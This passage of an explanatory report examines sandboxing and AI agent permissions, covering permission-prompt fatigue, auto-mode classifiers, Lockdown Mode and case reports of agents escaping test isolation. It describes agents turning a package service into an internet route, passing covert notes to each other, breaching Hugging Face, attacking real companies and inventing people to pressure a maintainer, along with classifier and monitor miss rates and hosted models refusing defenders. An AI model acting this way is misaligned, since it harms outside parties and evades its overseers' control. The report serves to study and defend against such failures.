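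None of these statements includes figures for missed attacks or slower computers. A product outside the kernel could miss attacks because it receives only what Microsoft's code reports, and the first release does not cover network traffic. Moving a product out of the kernel is also likely in principle to slow the computer, because each event has to cross the boundary and a blocking decision has to come back. The size of the slowdown depends on how many events cross, as it did for the database in the CHERI experiments.

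Commercial interests complicate these judgements. Security vendors sell products whose value depends partly on deep access, and Microsoft both designs the interface and sells a competing product. IlSoftware.it notes that detection will increasingly pass through a single component that Microsoft controls, which may make vendors less independent. A fault in that component could also affect many security products at once.

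There is no before-and-after comparison yet. When one becomes possible, it will be hard to attribute a fall in crashes to the boundary alone, because CrowdStrike now releases its detection data in stages and Microsoft is tightening its requirements for all drivers. Outages on the scale of July 2024 are also so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence that the boundary works.

### How many developers use a sandbox

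Both of these changes came from a company that controls a platform. Where sandboxing is optional, most developers do without it.

Apple has required applications in its Mac App Store to run in a sandbox since 2012, but developers who distribute their programs elsewhere can choose whether to use one. *State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger et al., 2019) examined more than 8,000 Mac applications and found that over nine in ten of those from the store used the sandbox, compared with about one in ten of those from other sources. The gap is too large to be an accident, but it doesn't measure how many developers the rule persuaded, because programs that can't work in the sandbox leave the store or never enter it, which raises the store's rate without making any program safer. The software company Panic, for example, withdrew its web editor Coda from the store in 2014 after struggling with the restrictions.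 A sandboxed application can also request broad permissions, so the rate is weak evidence of how much authority the sandbox removes.

On Linux and related systems, developers can make a program give up authority when it starts. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024) searched all the packages of four open-source operating systems for five mechanisms that do this, and found that less than 1% used any of them directly. Many more used one indirectly, for instance through another program. Some packages also contain only fonts or documentation and need no sandbox, so the share of suitable programs that run with some protection must be higher than 1%.

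How hard a mechanism is to use seems to matter. Linux's Seccomp lets a developer specify which requests a program may make to the kernel. The developer has to know every request the program and its libraries need, because omitting one can make the program fail. OpenBSD's Pledge uses broad categories instead, such as reading files or using the network, and its companion Unveil limits which files a program can see. One package, gmid, supports several systems. Its developers wrote 549 lines of code for Seccomp, 96 for Pledge and Unveil together, and 28 for Capsicum, a mechanism from FreeBSD.

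Some developers avoid this work by copying existing lists. The application system Flatpak took its list of forbidden requests from an older program, whose list drew on a third. But a list written for one program may be too strict or too loose for another. Lefeuvre and colleagues found the same problem when developers draw boundaries by hand.

*Playing in the Sandbox* (2025) asked seven developers with experience of Seccomp to sandbox the same application. Their approaches and designs differed. The study suggests that Seccomp is hard to use partly because it is so powerful. It offers a general programming language with a syntax close to machine code, but most developers only want to state what their program needs. For example, the compression tool xz runs with fewer restrictions by default on Linux than on OpenBSD, although Linux has the more capable mechanism.

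A sample of seven people can show what goes wrong but is too small to estimate how often. All seven had used Seccomp before, so the sample leaves out developers who looked at it and gave up, whose reasons would explain more about low adoption. Both studies still suggest that labour is the main obstacle. Adding a sandbox takes a developer days, users notice it only if it breaks, and most of the loss from a break-in falls on people other than the developer.

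### Permission requests in coding agents

Coding agents produce a different kind of record because they can ask for permission one action at a time. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user before it changed a file or ran most commands. The user decided whether to allow these actions, like the guard at the door in Saltzer and Schroeder's description of access control.

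Claude Code users accept almost all of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93%, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Both figures come from Anthropic's own records, and no independent count exists.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the commands. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, whereas they have little reason to reject a request to run the project's tests.

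By June 2026, according to the same records, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Most of these rules were broad enough to cover nearly any command, for instance by allowing every Python program. Also, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests. Many users had therefore turned off nearly all the permission requests that interrupted them.

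The most direct evidence about attention comes from an experiment in which a research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent. Once per session, the company replaced a normal request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. But fatigue can't be the main reason dangerous commands got through, since testers let through about 83% of them even when fresh. Testers may have assumed that a request from the tool was safe. They also worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not destroy anything of their own, so people working on real projects would probably catch more. Even so, the catch rate on real projects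 would have to be several times higher than in the study for approvals to give the protection assumed in the agent benchmarks, where every approval counts as a careful decision.

### How a boundary allows more autonomy

A sandbox lets an agent ask for permission less often. In October 2025 Anthropic released one for the commands that Claude Code runs. A command inside it can change files only in the project's folder and can connect only to approved servers. The agent asks the user for permission only when it needs to go outside these limits.

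Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why an agent's network access and its ability to change files must both be limited. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and one that can change any file could alter the system's settings to give itself that access.

In the company's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, three of which the user should refuse. If the sandbox removes 84 harmless ones, 16 remain, and nearly one in five of those should be refused. The user is interrupted less often and has more reason to read each request, while the agent can work for longer unattended. The sandbox removes authority that most tasks do not need, which lets the user stop supervising how the agent uses the rest.

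The 84% comes from people who build the product and know how to configure it. Other users may see a smaller reduction if their work depends on outside services. The figure also counts requests, not prevented accidents, so it measures convenience better than safety. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new ability and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in sandbox restricts commands, but the agent's file-editing tools and connections to other services run outside it.

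The version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers gives each session full authority over a temporary machine, so the agent can install or delete anything there. The passwords and keys that give access to the user's projects stay outside that machine. When the agent wants to send finished code to GitHub, it contacts an intermediary program, which checks that the code is going to the agreed branch of the project and only then adds the real credential. The agent therefore never holds a key that an attacker could steal. OpenSSH's worker similarly obtains signatures without seeing the private key. This design works well for programming because a coding task needs many actions inside the project and only a few interactions with anything outside it, most of them predictable.

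### Replacing the user's approval with a classifier

Besides the sandbox, Anthropic has since given most approvals to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether each action may go ahead. This "auto mode" became the default for many Claude Code customers in August 2026, and in October the company announced that it would extend the mode to most of its other applications. The classifier reduces interruptions, but unlike a sandbox it relies on a model's judgement and can make mistakes.

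The classifier is partly isolated. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read or the agent's explanations. Text planted in those pages or files therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic found that giving the classifier the withheld material made it worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The restriction also makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent proposes cancelling "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

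The developers had to balance blocking harmless actions against letting dangerous ones through. A fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The share of dangerous actions is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 real cases. A wrong block causes fairly little disruption, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed, and after three blocks in a row the program asks the user.

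In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It caught 800 that the tester had approved, while testers caught only six that it missed. Requiring both approvals would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. On this evidence, the average user's approval adds very little protection once a good classifier is in place. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and an expert examining one important command may do better than a tester on the fiftieth request.

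Evidence from normal use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and another AI model graded the harm. The sample included only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, so these percentages don't measure the rate of harm across all sessions. Anthropic also reports that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review, but keen and productive programmers may be more likely to try a new mode, and the number of changes doesn't measure their value.

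Anthropic commissioned some of the tests from outside firms. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on the same models with no permission checks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so most of the protection came from the models themselves and auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. The effect of automatic review is clearer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a reduction of about 70%. The figures are a poor guide to which product is safer, because the attackers had refined their texts against an older Claude model, the test left out the makers' own browser protections, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly afterwards.

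Another firm, Apollo Research, planted artificial attacks in records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. An attacker who can try repeatedly could exploit those misses, but an agent cannot open a folder outside the sandbox however many times it tries, unless the sandbox has a flaw. The sandbox can therefore block access to everything that a task predictably does not need, leaving the classifier to check actions whose safety depends on what the user meant.

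### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers people who handle sensitive information an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that limits ChatGPT's autonomy by switching off many of its connections to the outside world. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and personal accounts began to receive it in June. OpenAI wrote that the setting was first intended for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people do not need it.

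OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page updated in December 2026, lists the mode's restrictions. A planted instruction may still hijack the model, and the restrictions are mainly meant to stop stolen data from leaving. In Willison's terms, the mode removes the third of the three dangerous permissions, communication with the outside.

| Function | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date or missing |
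| Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources | Off |
| Agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Images from the web | Off |
| Network access for code written in ChatGPT's editor | Off |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, but users can still upload files themselves |
| Memory, image generation and sharing a conversation | Unchanged |

Browsing is one function that the mode keeps in part. The address of a web request can carry stolen text, so ChatGPT reads copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. This way, no request leaves the company's network. The user can still read most of the web but may miss news published that day.

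According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful in Lockdown Mode. Claude Code's sandbox also limits network access but lets the agent do more, mainly because a programmer's files are usually already inside the sandbox, while a research assistant needs material from sources that nobody can list in advance. In terms of the earlier model of benefit, the sandbox keeps most of the valuable pairs of functions together, while Lockdown Mode separates them.

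The mode's safety benefit is harder to establish. For the routes they cover, its blocks are more reliable than a classifier because they don't depend on a model's judgement. But OpenAI warns that data may still escape through connected applications, unexpected combinations of functions or new techniques. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer. In workspaces managed by an organisation, the mode doesn't automatically disable every connected application, so the protection depends on which ones the administrator allows. The mode also doesn't change Codex's network access.

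OpenAI's announcement and help page contain no figures for how many people use the mode, how many attacks it has stopped or how much less its users get done. Simply comparing users with and without the mode would mislead. People who turn it on expect to be targets, so they might suffer more attacks than other users even if it works well. Those who keep it on are also likely to have rarely needed the missing functions.

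Users can turn the mode off for a single chat. This makes it more practical, because someone who needs a current source for one question can keep the protection in other chats. But when ChatGPT browses live, it reads pages written by strangers, and if the user has pasted a confidential document into the same chat, that chat again has all three of the dangerous permissions.

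## Case reports of failed isolation and of restricted access

Unlike rollout records, which cover many users, a case report follows one failure closely enough to show where isolation broke down. In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real companies or people during tests of the agents' hacking skills. In these tests, secret text called a flag is hidden on a simulated network, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. To measure everything the model can do, testers usually switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using it for attacks, so safety depends heavily on isolating the test from real systems.

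OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents breaching a boundary. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a boundary that was missing because of a configuration mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had deliberately given its agents internet access, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

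| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended boundary | No internet access, and no contact between agents on separate tasks | No internet access | Open internet, but no access to AISI's other systems |
| Opening | Unknown flaws in a service that the sandboxes could reach | A live connection that nobody had noticed | The access that the testers had granted |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, months after the earliest case | AISI's security team |
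| Harm | Intrusion into Hugging Face's servers, with loss of credentials and some private data | Break-ins at outside organisations, with loss of credentials and data | None found |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but when agents needed extra software, they could use an internal service to download packages. In late May, during training, agents found a way to make this service send other requests to the internet. The service had become a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. Agents also left notes for each other on the service, using it as an unintended communication channel.

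An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled the next warning did not learn how significant it was. In early July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed testing. Agents soon regained internet access and set up a new message board.

The test that followed had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took full control of one. Most of these agents already had the correct flag, but they had read that the grader also checked how an agent found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

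Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, by which time the agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

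The agents' isolation from each other failed, as did their isolation from the internet. Agents on separate tasks shared discoveries and divided the work, so the group could do more than any single run. A few agents refused to take part, but this did not stop the others.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning, which did not cover these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitor. The failed isolation also delayed OpenAI's own work. The company paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

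### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In a second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Mythos 5 then used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the third incident, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into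 one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity.

Anthropic initially described these events as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models treated the internet as part of a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic (2026) later revised this view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

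The incidents therefore had two causes, an open connection and a model that used it too readily. Anthropic still believes a sealed environment would have prevented them. That is plausible, because these models used a path that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws to create one.

The later assessment also tested which safeguards would have caught the three incidents. Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to treat the incident as having no real consequences. This supports the decision to withhold an agent's explanations from the auto-mode classifiers, although they would still have failed to block one incident.

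### AISI's deliberate access

AISI ran one type of hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. Its sandbox kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But the sandbox did not protect people outside the institute whom an agent could reach through the internet.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

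AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The agents' permissions had stayed the same while their capability grew, which made those permissions more dangerous.

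Difficulty seems to have contributed to agents exceeding the limits, as it did at OpenAI. A mistake in some of AISI's instructions led agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because agents also exceeded the limits in some runs where they had what they needed.

### Why the reports do not give a failure rate

The share of reviewed runs that were affected was one in 12 at AISI and about one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million records, including many unrelated to hacking, and the total rose to seven affected runs, or about one in 69 million. Anthropic's two rates cover nearly the same failures and differ mainly because the later search included far more harmless records.

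These figures don't measure the chance that a boundary will fail. Estimating that chance would require a count of comparable runs, with similar models, tasks and boundaries. The runs would also have to be independent, and at AISI they were not, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. All of Anthropic's incidents came from environments built by the same partner, so that partner's practices may explain much of the total.

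A failure also becomes a case report only if somebody notices and publishes it. Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs with internet access, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. Organisations rarely publish a separate report about a boundary that held. One exception is METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders (METR, 2026).

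The rates would not apply to ordinary products in any case. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. But a single breach disproves a claim that a sandbox is sealed, however many earlier runs passed without one. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

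### Hugging Face's refused requests

During the same intrusion, a restriction hindered the defenders. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face sent records of it to leading AI models through their makers' commercial services. The records contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the providers, and Fortune (2026) says only that the model came from one of the leading US companies.

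Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face's analysis agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within the company.

The refusal left Hugging Face without a tool for part of an emergency, but the company does not say how much time it lost. A capable substitute limited the loss. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the US government was considering a ban on open-source models, which could make such a substitute harder to obtain.

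The safeguards failed here because the same text can serve an investigator or an attacker. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised other defenders to have their own model ready before an incident. The case does not show how often safeguards block defenders, or how many attackers the same safeguards stopped.

### The suspension of Fable

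On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable's use for some cybersecurity tasks.

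The order targeted only some users and did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so they lost what Fable offered beyond those models rather than all access to AI.

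*Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July. By the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's generally available models had classifiers that checked requests and answers in real time and blocked prohibited work, such as writing malware. Selected partners could use Mythos 5 without these safeguards.

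Classifiers restrict less than a suspension does, because a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet is unaffected. They hinder people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, as Hugging Face's did. Nobody has published an estimate of the misuse that the 19-day suspension prevented, so its benefit can't be compared with the harm it caused.

### Who received access through Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding security flaws, to selected defenders so that they could repair software before attackers had similar tools. The project began with twelve large technology partners, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Next Web later put the number at about 50 organisations, which Anthropic considered the most important defenders, and Anthropic then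 added 150 more.

In its first results, Anthropic reported that a release from one partner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, contained over five times the normal number of patches, and that another partner, Oracle, was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. It also reported that the model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic chose which successes to report and provided no comparison group.

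Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, much of which depends on a few maintainers. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November on its public dashboard.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
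| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck made a separate count from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding. He found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By his count, about 4% of the reported flaws had a fix, compared with about 12% by the dashboard's count.

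The two sources already differed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger while the dashboard showed 421. Garrity suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly, so the lower figure may reflect poor record-keeping as well as slow repair. Many reports were also recent. The ledger listed only 2,096 reported flaws without a fix in September, so more than half of the 4,866 were added in about two months. Even by the higher figure, seven in eight reported flaws remain unpatched.

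### Access or repair capacity

For open-source software, a shortage of people's time limited the benefit more than restricted access to the model did. About 28,000 of the possible flaws had been neither reviewed by outsiders nor reported directly to a maintainer. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step and says it has confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. Giving more people a model that finds flaws would lengthen this queue unless they also checked and repaired what it found.

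Incorrect reports also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low in severity. According to Garrity's September analysis, Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Resilient Cyber reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

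Repair can be fast when maintainers have time and receive good reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the maintainers of aiohttp, a library for web programs, wrote fixes for all eight reported problems and added them to their code within hours. Trail of Bits had already investigated the problems, so the maintainers did not have to sort real flaws from false ones. The companies in Glasswing had a similar advantage because they could assign their own engineers to the work, so their limit was probably access to the model.

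Money can relieve part of the shortage. The Atlantic Council notes that the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven technology companies and AI developers to help maintainers deal with the reports. Anthropic has also released a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort the results themselves.

A patch protects users only after they install it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw in Linux that an Anthropic employee reported. The kernel's developers fixed it in mid-October, but at the end of the month two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, had not passed the fix on to all their users.

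Some flaws are also more worth fixing than others. A later issue of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that of roughly 95,000 flaws recorded in 2026, only about 200 had entered the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. The number of patches is therefore a poor measure of how many break-ins were prevented. Fixing the few flaws that attackers would have used could provide most of the benefit, but nobody can identify them all in advance.

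### The dispute over restricted release

The argument for restricting access is that, if everyone had the strongest models, attackers could exploit flaws before defenders fixed them. Attacks have already become cheaper. Hackaday reports that OpenAI used an unreleased model to produce 948 working attacks on a standard Linux system for about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 each. Each let an ordinary user, or a program already inside a sandbox, take control of the machine. A hacking competition had historically paid $20,000 for one attack of this kind. OpenAI reported the flaws so that developers could fix them, which a criminal would not do.

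Restriction can also deny attackers a capability they can't easily get elsewhere. In a test described in *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, the security company Hacktron found that leading models adapted an attack to a new target in hours, while the openly available models it tried failed. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow, so this kind of restriction delays attackers.

Supporters of wider access reply that the delay harms defenders more than attackers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender" after the July intrusion. His company had followed its providers' rules during the attack, while the attacking agents ran with reduced safeguards. A programme for about 200 selected organisations also leaves out most hospitals, schools and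 small firms, which attackers can still target.

Withholding a model does not keep the flaws it finds secret. The developers of OpenSSH have several times seen AI tools identify a flaw that another researcher then found independently. During the ten days of OpenAI's search, other contributors patched more than 100 similar flaws in Linux. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

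These findings are compatible with Hacktron's test, because finding a flaw and turning it into a reliable attack are different tasks. Restricting the strongest models may slow the development of attacks while other people continue to find flaws. The delay is useful only if defenders repair software in the meantime, and judging by the Glasswing figures, many open-source projects seem unable to do so fast enough yet. Restriction therefore works best alongside support for maintainers. Without that support, attackers may obtain comparable models while thousands of known flaws remain open.

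According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), Anthropic began in August to let business customers have its strongest model, Mythos 5, scan their code and receive the results without getting access to the model itself. This arrangement suits predictable tasks such as scanning code, and it reaches far more defenders than the original programme. It would not have met Hugging Face's need in July, because investigators reconstructing an attack have to ask a model new questions as evidence emerges.
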